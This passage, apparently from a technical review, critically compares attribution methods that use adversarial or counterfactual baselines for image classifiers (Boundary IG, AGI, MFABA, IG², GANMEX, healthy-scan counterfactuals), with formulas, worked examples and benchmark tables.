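The formula also means that the feature values affect the total but no longer affect the shares. The inputs (0,5) and (5/3,0) also have a margin of 5, and the L2 rule gives both of them (4.5, 0.5). For (0,5), x₁ gets 90% of the credit although its value is zero. This avoids the problem of black pixels receiving no credit, but in a linear model every input gets the same percentages. The attribution then reflects which features the boundary is most sensitive to, not how a particular input got its score. In a deep network the percentages vary because different inputs are close to different segments of the boundary.

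The example has a single margin, which must be zero at the boundary. A network with many classes has a separate score for each, and a tie between two of them does not fix the value of either. Boundary IG explains the logit of the predicted class, and *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an attack changes the logits of classes A, B and C from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6. The prediction changes from C to B, but the logit of C rises. The attributions for C would then add up to −0.05, as if the features of the original image counted against its own class. The probability of C does fall, from about 0.36 to 0.34, so MFABA uses probabilities instead. The nearest-boundary principle also leaves the choice of score open.

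### Testing Boundary IG on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested their methods on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet images, each with a human-drawn box around the object. They used two versions of the ResNet50 network: a standard one, and a robust one trained to keep its predictions under perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3. They computed four scores, all of which are better when higher:

- Overlap is the area shared by the box and the pixels with positive attributions, divided by the area that the two cover together.
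- Energy is the share of the total positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- Positive percentage is the positive attribution inside the box as a share of all attribution there, ignoring signs.
- Concentration is higher when the attributions inside the box lie close to their center of mass.

Each cell lists the score on the standard network first and the robust network second. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) also uses adversarial examples, but integrates along the attack's curved path.

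| Method | Overlap | Energy | Positive percentage | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary IG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 4.35 / 5.03 |
| Boundary saliency map | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.88 / 4.12 |
| AGI | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 4.01 / 4.32 |
| Saliency map | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.92 / 4.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 3.94 / 4.25 |
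| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 4.06 / 4.23 |
| IG | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 4.37 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 3.93 / 4.34 |

Boundary IG has the best score in nearly every column. Its largest lead is in positive percentage, but it has an advantage on that score by construction. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) points out that the closest boundary point leads to positive attributions. In the linear formula, f(x) is positive and wᵢ² cannot be negative, so no feature can get a negative share, whether it belongs to the object or the background. Morasso and colleagues see this as a loss of information, since a doctor may want to know whether a larger hippocampus counts for or against a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. They advise reading the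 change in each feature and its average gradient separately.

The overlap score has the same bias. If the box covers half the image and the signs are random, the expected overlap is about 0.33, which is what most of the methods score. A useless map that marks every pixel as positive would get 0.5, more than any method in the table.

Energy is a fairer test because it measures where the positive attribution falls. On the standard network, Boundary IG scores 0.54, ahead of IG at 0.50 and AGI at 0.48 but just behind SmoothGrad at 0.55. Its lead is much clearer on the robust network. The boundary saliency map does no better than the ordinary one on either network, so the normal vector of the closest segment, which motivated the approach, doesn't by itself help to locate the object.

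A closer baseline doesn't clearly help either. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with PGD alone. On the robust network, this increased the baselines' average distance from 2.62 to 2.87, but the energy score rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76.

All these scores rest on the assumption that a good explanation highlights the area inside the box. Wang and colleagues warn that many boxes miss relevant objects or are too large. Even a perfect box may not contain everything the network uses. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, IG marked both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf it was on, and the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction. In a further test of how well the highlighted area matches the box, SmoothGrad beat Boundary IG on the standard network. Wang and colleagues respond that SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the network, so it may be less faithful to the original.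 That defense is reasonable, but it implies that a method can be better at locating objects even if it explains the model less well.

Zhu and colleagues later compared the methods without using boxes. On ResNet-50, Boundary IG did better than IG on insertion (0.29 against 0.15) but worse on deletion (0.049 against 0.030, where lower is better). The same was true on two other networks. Because of the search, Boundary IG processed 0.37 ImageNet images per second, while IG processed 6.76.

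### Does the search remove the choice of baseline?

Wang and colleagues suggest that Boundary IG frees users from selecting a baseline. Their best example is a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that the network labels "Labrador retriever". IG's attributions for the two dogs conflict when the baseline is changed from black to white, while Boundary IG mainly marks the black dog. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", while removing the white dog left it unchanged. This supports Boundary IG's attribution for that picture, though it is a single case.

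*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) goes further and states that using adversarial examples as baselines eliminates the ambiguity. Users no longer have to decide between black, white and blurred baselines, but they or the software's developers still have to choose a norm, the units, a score to explain, a set of attacks and a fallback for when those attacks fail.

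The 2017 paper's warning about adversarial baselines applies only in part. Boundary IG perturbs the elephant picture itself instead of a picture of a microscope, so no foreign object gets into the explanation. However, its baseline looks exactly like the input, so it almost completely fails the paper's requirement that a baseline contain no signal. On the standard ImageNet network, the average distance of 0.55 is spread over some 150,000 color values between 0 and 1. If it were spread evenly, each value would change by about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image.

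The difference x − x′ is the adversarial perturbation, and IG multiplies it by the average gradient, so any peculiarity of the attack directly affects the attribution. Whether this is an artifact depends on what we want to know. If the network relies on faint patterns that people can't see, an attribution that marks them describes the network correctly. But it explains how the prediction could change, and the same patterns may not be what makes the network recognize elephants in ordinary pictures. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) also argues that this whole family of methods gives less accurate attributions because the attacks pass through inputs unlike the training data.

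To avoid such inputs, Morasso and colleagues require the baseline to lie within the data distribution as well as on the boundary. Their search for two-class models repeatedly picks a random training example from the class the model currently considers less likely and moves toward it, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5. They run the search many times and use the boundary point nearest to the input as the baseline. In two dimensions, the points matched the boundary found by an exact method. However, all the tests used synthetic data, and moving between examples doesn't guarantee realism, since a point halfway between two photographs usually looks like a double exposure.

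### Why robust training narrows the gap

Robust training makes the network's gradient change more slowly around each input. Wang and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around x, then the gradients at x and at the nearest boundary point x′ differ by at most λ · ‖x − x′‖. With a small enough λ, the ordinary saliency map is nearly the same as the boundary saliency map, and there is no need to search for x′. But robust training also moves the boundary farther from the inputs. On ImageNet, the average distance rose from 0.55 to 2.62, so λ has to fall by a factor of almost five before the bound gets tighter.

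The measured differences were smaller for the robust network. On ImageNet, the L2 distance between the two saliency maps fell from 8.48 to 0.41, and the distance between IG and Boundary IG fell from 17.07 to 0.69. These figures exaggerate the change if the robust network just has smaller gradients. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues also compare the directions of the saliency map and the normal vector, which don't depend on size. The cosine distance, which is 0 when two directions match, only about halved on ImageNet, from 0.28 to 0.13, but fell from 0.44 to 0.05 on CIFAR10.

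A steady gradient can't fully explain why IG and Boundary IG converge. In the linear example the gradient is constant, yet IG with a zero baseline gives (3,2) and Boundary IG gives (4.5, 0.5), because x − x′ differs. With a black baseline, x − x′ is the image, and with the nearest boundary point it is the perturbation. For the two attributions to match up to scale, the perturbation has to resemble the image. This may happen in robust networks, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the gradients of these networks more closely aligned with their inputs.

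Boundary IG led IG in energy score by 0.04 on the standard network and by 0.09 on the robust one, so by this measure the choice of baseline mattered more after robust training. These scores do not support the 2021 version's conclusion that plain IG on a robust network gives effectively identical explanations with much less computation.

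## What happens when an adversarial search supplies both the baseline and the path?

Boundary IG uses an attack only to find its baseline, then integrates along a straight line between that baseline and the input. Several other methods integrate along the attack's route, so one search supplies both the baseline and the path. Users no longer choose either directly, but every search setting affects both.

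### AGI takes one route for each rival class

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, treat a classification as a set of discriminations. A network that labels a picture "koala" has also decided that it doesn't show a polecat or a roll of toilet tissue. Because the class probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to 0. If t is the predicted class, then

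∇f_t(x) = −Σ_{i≠t} ∇f_i(x)

Lowering the probability of the predicted class is therefore the same as raising the combined probability of its rivals. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) takes these rivals one at a time. For a rival class i, it starts at the input and does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of f_i and keep only the sign of each entry.
2. Multiply the signs by a step size ε. The resulting step d moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, to raise f_i.
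3. Multiply the gradient of f_t by d, pixel by pixel, and subtract the result from the running attributions. The subtraction is needed because the search runs from input to baseline, while the integral runs the other way.
4. Take the step, and repeat until the network predicts class i or the search reaches its maximum number of steps.

AGI then adds up the attributions from all the searches. ImageNet has 999 classes other than the predicted one, so Pan and colleagues sample 20 of them. A search that runs out of steps before reaching an adversarial example still contributes to the sum.

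Pan and colleagues prefer this route to a straight line because the network separates the classes in its penultimate layer, not in pixel space. The last layer is usually linear, so steepest ascent within the penultimate layer follows a straight line. They infer that steepest ascent on the pixels traces the same line, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the penultimate layer computes x₁ and x₂², and the score is their sum. Within the layer, the steepest direction is always (1,1). The gradient with respect to the inputs is (1, 2x₂), and a small step along it changes the layer's two values in the ratio 1 to 4x₂². As x₂ rises from 1 to 2, that ratio goes from 1 to 4 to 1 to 16, so the route through the layer bends.

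The sum over rivals is also weakly justified. The gradient identity holds for gradients taken at the same point, but searches for different rivals soon reach different points. Completeness applies to each search separately, so if the predicted class's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in all 20 searches, the attributions add up to about 16. They can be read as shares of a probability only if they are divided by 20.

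On 1,000 ImageNet images and the InceptionV3 network, AGI had an insertion score of 0.561, against 0.294 for IG with a black baseline. The plain saliency map scored 0.537, above AGI's scores with one rival class (0.408) or ten (0.532). AGI did worse on deletion than both IG and the saliency map. Pan and colleagues give deletion less weight when the deletion scores are this small, because removing pixels can act as an attack on the network.

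The choice of rival classes also changes what the attribution explains. AGI highlighted only the animal when it contrasted a koala with toilet tissue, but it also highlighted the tree trunk when it contrasted the koala with a polecat, plausibly because polecats don't live in trees. Both contrasts are sensible, but a user who just asks "why koala?" gets a mixture that depends on which rival classes were sampled.

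### MFABA reuses the gradients of an untargeted attack

Zhu and colleagues drop the target classes in MFABA, since a search aimed at one class can bypass a nearer boundary with another. Their attack raises the loss, which grows as the probability of the original class falls, and it stops as soon as the prediction changes. This usually takes 3 to 10 steps. If the search passes through the points x₀ (the input), x₁ and so on up to xₙ, feature i receives

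Aᵢ = Σⱼ ½ · [∂L/∂xᵢ(xⱼ) + ∂L/∂xᵢ(xⱼ₊₁)] · (xⱼ₊₁,ᵢ − xⱼ,ᵢ)

Here L is the loss. The attributions sum to roughly the increase in L from the input to the adversarial example, so a positive value means that changing the feature helped move the network's prediction away from the original class. The formula, which Zhu and colleagues derive from a second-order Taylor expansion, is the trapezoidal rule. The attack has already computed nearly all of these gradients, so the attribution requires almost no extra computation. On CIFAR100, using the gradients at both ends of each step instead of one reduced the error in the total from 10.2% to 4.2%.

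MFABA has two versions. The "smooth" version moves every pixel by the same amount, as AGI does, while the "sharp" version moves pixels in proportion to their gradients. The table lists insertion and then deletion scores for the sharp version and other methods.

| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Images per second, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.322 / 0.045 | 0.147 / 0.030 | 0.097 / 0.025 | 6.76 |
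| Boundary IG | 0.484 / 0.056 | 0.291 / 0.049 | 0.227 / 0.039 | 0.37 |
| AGI | 0.463 / 0.059 | 0.370 / 0.038 | 0.291 / 0.032 | 0.28 |
| MFABA, sharp | 0.541 / 0.063 | 0.324 / 0.057 | 0.286 / 0.041 | 51.58 |

MFABA is about 180 times as fast as AGI, but its scores don't support the "more faithful" in its full name. Of the four methods compared, it has the best insertion score on only one of the three networks and the worst deletion score on all three.

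The later *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses transferable attacks for attribution. The adversarial examples from these attacks also fool networks other than the one used to make them. Such attacks may find more general decision boundaries and rely less on one network's quirks. However, if those quirks influenced the prediction, an explanation of that network should include them.

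*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* tried nine attacks in this framework. Depending on the attack, the insertion score ranged from 0.271 to 0.438 on ResNet-50 and from 0.396 to 0.636 on MaxViT-T, a vision transformer, so the choice of attack, which the framework leaves open, matters. The final method, AttEXplore++, uses different attacks for different networks. It had a better insertion score than AttEXplore on all five networks, but a worse deletion score on all five. On MaxViT-T, SmoothGrad, which uses no attack, did better than AttEXplore++ on both scores.

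Recent papers have continued to look for better attacks. *ABE* (2025) criticizes AGI for exploring only targeted attacks and MFABA for relying on a basic attack. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) uses an attack that explores both coarse and fine image structure, and reports an average gain of 13% in insertion score over AttEXplore.

### IG² moves the input toward a reference

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, use an actual example of another class to guide the search. The method has six steps:

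1. Choose a reference xʳ from a different class.
2. Record the reference's internal representation f̃(xʳ), which by default is the list of activations in the penultimate layer.
3. Starting at the input, compute how the squared distance between the current representation and the reference's changes with each pixel.
4. Divide this gradient by its length W, and move the image a fixed distance η in the opposite direction.
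5. Store the new image, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of steps.
6. Integrate the gradient of the predicted class's output along the stored images.

Zhuo and Ge call the route GradPath and its endpoint GradCF. GradCF is the baseline, while the reference only shows the search where to go. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γⱼ) · ∂‖f̃(γⱼ) − f̃(xʳ)‖²/∂xᵢ · η/Wⱼ

where γⱼ is the j-th stored image. The first gradient measures how the pixel affects the prediction, and the second measures how it affects the distance from the reference. The method's name refers to this product of two gradients. A background pixel that changes the representation but not the predicted class's output gets no credit. The search doesn't stop when the prediction changes and, unlike most attacks, doesn't have to stay close to the input.

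Zhuo and Ge illustrate IG² with f(x) = max(x₁, x₂ − 1). The input is (3,3), with an output of 3, and the reference is (0,0). On the straight line between them, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so IG attributes 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. If the output serves as the representation, IG² first lowers x₁ to about 2, where x₁ and x₂ − 1 are equal. It then keeps lowering whichever is larger and zigzags to a baseline near (0,1). Both features receive credit, which Zhuo and Ge consider more reasonable.

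Numerical error also makes the attributions in this example add up to more than the change in output. During the zigzag, each step lowers the output only until the other feature becomes the larger one, but the formula counts the whole step. Since x₁ moves by 3 and x₂ by 2, the attributions are about (3,2). They add up to 5, although the output fell by only 3. Smaller steps don't fix this, because the route keeps crossing the same kink in the function. Averaging the gradients at both ends of each step, as MFABA does, would give about (2,1), which adds up to the correct total.

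Zhuo and Ge compared IG² with six other methods on ImageNet, using an Inception-v3 network. The object score in this table is the probability that a random pixel of the annotated object ranks above a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance level. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, here for blocks of pixels.

| Method | Object score | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
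| IG, black baseline | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.205 | 8 |
| Guided IG | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.212 | 37 |
| Expected gradients | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.116 | 8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.747 | 0.561 | 0.274 | 3,150 |
| IG² | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.115 | 108 |

IG² is clearly ahead on two of the three scores. Its lead was smaller on a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they require, where its insertion score was 0.942, against 0.940 for expected gradients. Zhuo and Ge describe IG² as the first path method in which both the path and the baseline depend on the model, but AGI already had this property in 2021. They did not compare IG² with AGI, MFABA or Boundary IG, so these results don't show whether it improves on the methods most similar to it.

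A test on MNIST provides more direct evidence. For a handwritten 5 with references of 3, 6 and 9, IG² highlighted the gaps where extra strokes would produce the reference digit. Filling in those gaps changed the network's prediction to that digit. Expected gradients emphasized the upper right corner of the 5, but erasing that corner left the prediction unchanged. These results support using IG² to explain why the network predicted 5 and not 6, though they cover only a few examples.

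### What IG² leaves open

The search still needs six settings. Zhuo and Ge examined each of them:

| Setting | Default | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Random examples from other classes, usually about 10, with averaged attributions | The reference's class matters, while the particular example matters relatively little |
| Layer | Penultimate | On wafer maps, other layers changed the attributions only slightly |
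| Step size | Set for each dataset | Small steps gave less noise but missed parts of the object, and large steps did the reverse |
| Number of steps | 500 to 2,000 | Little effect once the distance had nearly stopped falling |
| Normalization | Divide by the L2 length | Moving only the pixels with the largest gradients reduced noise, but weakened some relevant areas |
| Similarity measure | Euclidean distance | On ImageNet, cosine similarity lowered the object score by 0.055 but raised insertion by 0.018; the L1 norm lowered them by 0.065 and 0.028 |

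Zhuo and Ge reported scores only for their tests of the reference and the similarity measure. For the other settings, they mostly compared example pictures, which can reveal large effects but not small ones.

The choice of reference has the clearest effect on the explanation. On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge compared references from random classes with references from classes among the network's top predictions for the image. Using the top predictions raised the object score from 0.864 to 0.905 for pictures with a distracting second object, but lowered it from 0.781 to 0.755 for pictures with a plain background. Zhuo and Ge suggest choosing the type of reference to suit the picture, but this requires someone to decide what counts as a distraction before explaining the prediction.

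In a dataset of faces, scores fell as the reference differed from the input in more attributes other than the one being explained. References that shared the explained attribute gave the worst results. When the data include a natural contrast, such as normal wafers for a defective one, the user's question determines the reference. For most ImageNet photographs, the question doesn't determine a reference, and averaging over random references still requires choosing a distribution.

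### A curved route or a straight line?

In a linear model the search usually follows a straight line, but its settings still affect the attributions. For the margin 3x₁ + x₂ from the previous section, x₁ gets 90% of the attribution if each step follows the gradient. AGI's signed steps move both features equally, so x₁ gets 75%. If only the feature with the largest gradient moves, x₁ gets everything. Boundary IG gave the same shares with the L2, L∞ and L1 norms, respectively, so choosing a step rule here has the same effect as choosing a norm there.

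These paths also bias attributions toward positive values. With two classes, the rival's gradient is the negative of the predicted class's gradient, so AGI's products are never negative. Even a feature that lowers the predicted class's score gets a positive attribution, because the search changes it in whichever direction lowers the score further.

PGD attacks do follow curved paths in deep networks. Wang and colleagues, who proposed Boundary IG, object that these paths are usually "extremely non-linear" and that PGD alone may miss closer adversarial examples. They add that AGI doesn't satisfy the symmetry axiom when its path is curved. The objection about missing closer examples concerns the baseline more than the path, and its strength depends on the network. A second attack found much closer points on CIFAR10 but not on the standard ImageNet network, so poor baselines from PGD can't explain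 much of Boundary IG's lead over AGI on the ImageNet network.

The step size that Zhuo and Ge used on ImageNet suggests that an IG² route can also be erratic. According to their formula, 500 steps of length 1,024 make a route nearly four times as long as the straight line from an all-black to an all-white image of the same size. Such a route has to double back or curve a great deal unless it ends far outside the range of valid images.

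The main argument for curves is that they avoid saturated stretches, where large gradients cancel out in the total but still add noise to the map. GradPath follows a direction that quickly lowers the prediction. On average, over 100 examples from each of three datasets, it left the saturated region faster than a straight line or Guided IG's path. This is a good reason to avoid a long straight line from a black image, but a weaker one to avoid Boundary IG's very short lines. Because the search is designed to lower the output quickly, a rapid fall isn't independent evidence that the attributions are correct.

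Zhu and colleagues object to straight lines for a different reason. Some points on the line from an adversarial example may have a lower loss than the input, and they argue that these points distort the attribution. Their example heatmaps look cleaner when these points are left out. But leaving out part of a path generally breaks completeness, and a lower loss at a point doesn't mean that its gradient is irrelevant.

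Comparisons of AGI with Boundary IG can't isolate the effect of the path, because the methods also differ in their baselines and number of target classes. The comparisons also disagree, since Wang and colleagues' scores mostly favor Boundary IG, while Zhu and colleagues found AGI better on both insertion and deletion for two of three networks. A fair test of the path has to keep the baseline fixed. Pan and colleagues did this by replacing AGI's path with a straight line between the same endpoints, which made the heatmaps sparser, but they showed only example pictures.

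Zhuo and Ge ran such a test with scores, on wafer maps, which are charts of the defective chips on a silicon disc:

| Path | Baseline | Object score | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | Training data | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight line | GradCF | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | Black | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.050 |
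| Guided IG | Training data | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.043 |
| Guided IG | GradCF | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| GradPath | GradCF | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

On a straight line, replacing the black baseline with GradCF raised the object score by 0.113 and the insertion score by 0.013. Replacing the line with GradPath then added 0.004 to the object score and 0.056 to the insertion score. So nearly all of the improvement in locating the defect came from the baseline, and most of the improvement in insertion came from the path. GradCF isn't the best baseline for every path, since Guided IG located defects better with a baseline drawn from training data. Wafer maps are much simpler than photographs and have an obvious reference class, so the benefit of a curved path on ImageNet remains uncertain.

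## Do realistic counterfactuals make better baselines than adversarial ones?

Adversarial searches usually find baselines that only the network would place in another class. A slightly perturbed photograph of an apple still shows an apple, even if the network now labels it an orange. A realistic counterfactual would keep the fruit in the same place but give it the color and texture of an orange.

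Suppose the input is a photograph of an apple and the baseline is the same photograph with an orange in the apple's place. IG gives no credit to features that match the baseline, so only the features that distinguish the apple from the orange could receive any. Other photographs of oranges would also be realistic, but most would have a different background, which could receive credit too. The baseline therefore has to be close to the input as well as realistic. Closeness also helps keep the images along the path realistic. The image halfway between the apple and its orange version shows a reddish-orange fruit rather than two overlaid photographs.

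To get such a baseline, researchers either train a second model to generate it or search through real examples.

### Why class A and not class B?

*GANMEX* uses a realistic counterfactual as its baseline. It explains why a classifier chose class A over a particular class B by attributing the difference between the two classes' scores. With an all-zero baseline, the explanation hardly depends on B, because B's score usually stays near zero along the whole path. When the question is why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the ideal baseline keeps the C-shaped stroke that both digits share, erases the upper right of the 0 and closes the lower loop, so that only the changed regions can receive credit.

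The method builds on StarGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that converts images from one class to another. The generator G takes the input x and the class B and returns an image x̃. A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell generated images from real ones and returns the probability that an image is real. StarGAN also trains a network to judge the image's class, but GANMEX replaces it with the classifier it wants to explain and leaves that classifier's weights fixed. The generator learns to minimize

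λ₁ log(1 − D(x̃)) − λ₂ log S_B(x̃) + λ₃ ‖x − G(x̃, A)‖₁ + λ₄ ‖x − x̃‖₁

The first term falls as x̃ looks more real to the discriminator, and the second falls as S_B, the classifier's probability for class B, rises. The third is small if converting x̃ back to class A restores the input, and including this term helps training converge. The fourth keeps x̃ close to x. On MNIST digits in random colors, generators trained without the fourth term changed the digit's color, although color was unrelated to its class.

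The weights λ are free parameters. When the weight on the classifier's term was too low, some conversions failed, and when it was too high, the images became noisy and unrealistic. Too much weight on closeness made the baselines nearly identical to the input.

The most informative test used images made by pasting a pizza or a stop sign onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Each of the four combinations was a class. A good explanation of the choice between two classes should mark the part that differs, which is the object if both share the bedroom and the scene if both share the pizza. The score divides the average attribution per pixel in the shared area by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better.

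| Baseline for IG | Classes differ in object | Classes differ in scene |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX has the best score in both columns, but its score of 1.027 means that pixels of the shared object still received slightly more attribution than pixels of the scene, even though only the scene differed.

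Other tests gave mixed results. When *GANMEX* inverted the 100 highest-ranked pixels of each MNIST image, IG scored 1.421 with the generated baseline, 1.249 with the nearest training image and 0.614 with a zero baseline (higher is better). But in the retraining test ROAR, the nearest training image did better than the generated one (0.295 against 0.249). On two measures that change one pixel at a time, averaging over random images of the other class did best among the IG variants on all three datasets. The evidence for choosing a baseline from the other class is therefore stronger than the evidence for generating it.

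### A healthy version of the same patient

In medicine, the class to compare against is often "healthy", because a doctor wants to know what makes a scan look abnormal. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore argue that the baseline should be a healthy version of the same scan. An all-zero baseline gives little or no attribution to symptoms that appear as values near zero. In manometry, which records pressure in the esophagus during swallowing, low values can mean that the muscle isn't contracting.

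Their first method uses a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and reconstructs the image from it. The search starts from the code for the patient's image and changes it by gradient descent until the classifier gives the reconstructed image a 99% probability of being healthy, or until it has taken 50 steps. The last image becomes the baseline for ordinary IG. The search has no penalty for distance from the input, and Geiger and colleagues consider such a penalty unnecessary because the search starts close to the input.

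They evaluated the method on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and 277 brain scans with tumors, all correctly classified and with the diseased area marked. The table shows how well each baseline located this area, measured by the same object score as in the ImageNet test of IG².

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
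| All zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 50 training images, averaged | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 counterfactuals, averaged | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The counterfactuals clearly beat an all-zero baseline only on manometry, where missing pressure is the symptom. Zeros already worked well on the brain scans because tumors are bright. On the chest X-rays, where air shows up dark, an all-white image did best. The counterfactuals still put a smaller share of attribution outside the marked area than zeros did on all three datasets. A single counterfactual lowered this share from 0.85 to 0.73 on manometry, and averaged counterfactuals lowered it from 0.92 to 0.86 on chest X-rays and from 0.65 to 0.61 on brain scans.

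A later version of the study adds a diffusion model, which puts noise into the scan and then removes it while steering toward a healthy image. In this version, counterfactual baselines did better than IG² on every dataset. IG² searches for its baseline without requiring realism, so this is some evidence that realism helps, but IG² also uses a different path, which could explain the difference. Neither this study nor *GANMEX* compares realistic baselines with the adversarial ones of Boundary IG or AGI.

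Some researchers also integrate through the generator. Geiger and colleagues describe MedXGAN (Dravid et al., 2022), whose generator takes one latent code for anatomy and another for disease. Setting the disease code to zero gives a healthy version of the scan. MedXGAN's latent IG gradually increases this code from zero and averages the classifier's gradient over the generated images, so no image on the path superimposes two scans.

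It then multiplies this average by the total change in each pixel. That is correct for a straight line, but the generated images generally follow a curve. Suppose f = x₁ · x₂ and the path is (α, α²), from (0,0) to (1,1). The shortcut attributes 1/3 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂, which add up to 5/6, although the output rises by 1. The path integral from the first section gives 1/3 and 2/3.

Geiger and colleagues object that latent IG's path consists entirely of synthetic images and never includes the patient's actual scan. Their own method scored better than latent IG, but their adaptation of latent IG for the autoencoder follows a straight line between two generated images, so the comparison doesn't test whether moving through the latent space helps.

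### What the medical guarantee assumes

Geiger and colleagues define a perfect counterfactual baseline CF* by three conditions. The classifier's output for CF* is neutral, CF* equals the input everywhere outside a minimal set S of causal features, which they call pathological, and the difference between the outputs for the input and CF* depends only on S. In their first proposition, they state that IG with this baseline assigns zero to every feature outside S and that the attributions inside S add up to the whole change in output.

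Features outside S match the baseline, so they receive no attribution, just as black pixels receive none with a black baseline, and completeness assigns the full total to S. The same argument holds for any baseline that matches the input at some features. If an attack changed only three pixels of a scan, IG would assign attribution only to those three. The proposition concerns pathology only because it labels S pathological. It also doesn't show that every pathological feature receives attribution, since attributions inside S can be zero or cancel out.

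The definition also allows more than one baseline for the same input. Suppose a classifier's score is f = t + m − 1, where t is 1 if the scan shows a tumor and m is 1 if it carries a label from a specialist clinic. A positive score means "sick", and a score of 0 is neutral. A scan with both scores 1. Removing the tumor gives the baseline (t, m) = (0, 1), and removing the label gives (1, 0). Both baselines score 0 and meet the formal conditions, with different sets S.

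| Baseline | Tumor | Clinic label |
|---|---|---|
| Same scan without the tumor, (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Same scan without the label, (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| All zeros, (0,0) | 1 | 1 |

A doctor would choose the healthy baseline because it shows what a healthy version of the patient looks like, but the resulting map leaves out a shortcut that matters to the classifier as much as the tumor does. The map from the cruder zero baseline includes that shortcut. Attribution against a healthy baseline shows how the classifier responded to the disease, which is only part of why it classified the scan as sick.

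Real counterfactuals are never perfect, so the second proposition bounds the error of an approximate one. If b is any baseline,

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ (½ L ‖x − CF*‖ + G) · ‖b − CF*‖

L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and G is the largest partial derivative along the paths. The bound has two parts because a wrong baseline shifts the path, which changes the average gradient, and also changes the difference between the input and the baseline, which IG multiplies by that gradient.

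A baseline closer to CF* has a lower upper bound on its error, but its actual error isn't necessarily lower. Take f = x₁, with input (1,1) and CF* = (0,1), so the ideal attribution is (1,0). The baseline (0.5,1) is 0.5 away from CF* and gives (0.5,0), only half the ideal attribution to x₁. The baseline (0,4) is six times as far away but gives exactly (1,0). In a deep network, L can also be so large that the bound is of little practical use.

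An experiment with artificial tumors provides better evidence. Geiger and colleagues pasted tumor-shaped objects into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them, so the untouched scans were exact counterfactuals. As they moved the baseline from the exact counterfactual through the generated ones to all zeros, the attributions gradually worsened. Adding increasing noise to the generated baselines had the same effect on the real datasets. In the artificial task, however, the pasted object was the only difference between the classes, so the classifier had no clinic label to rely on.

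The study's measure of quality, overlap with the marked area, has a similar limitation, because a map scores well if it agrees with doctors, whether or not the classifier does. Geiger and colleagues also tried deletion tests, but these results too depended on what replaced the pixels. Deleting all attribution outside the diseased area didn't consistently give a map the best score. They concluded that such tests may show which pixels matter to the classifier, but not whether those pixels are medically meaningful, and stopped treating the tests as a measure of quality. But someone checking a classifier for shortcuts cares more about which pixels matter to the classifier.

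### Real examples instead of generated ones

Real examples of the other class are realistic by definition and require no generator, but it can be hard to find one close to the input. For photographs of house numbers, *GANMEX* found that random images of the target class were at an average distance of 15.4 from the input, compared with 5.9 for the nearest training image and 3.4 for the generated baseline. For MNIST digits, which vary less, the nearest training image was as close as the generated baseline.

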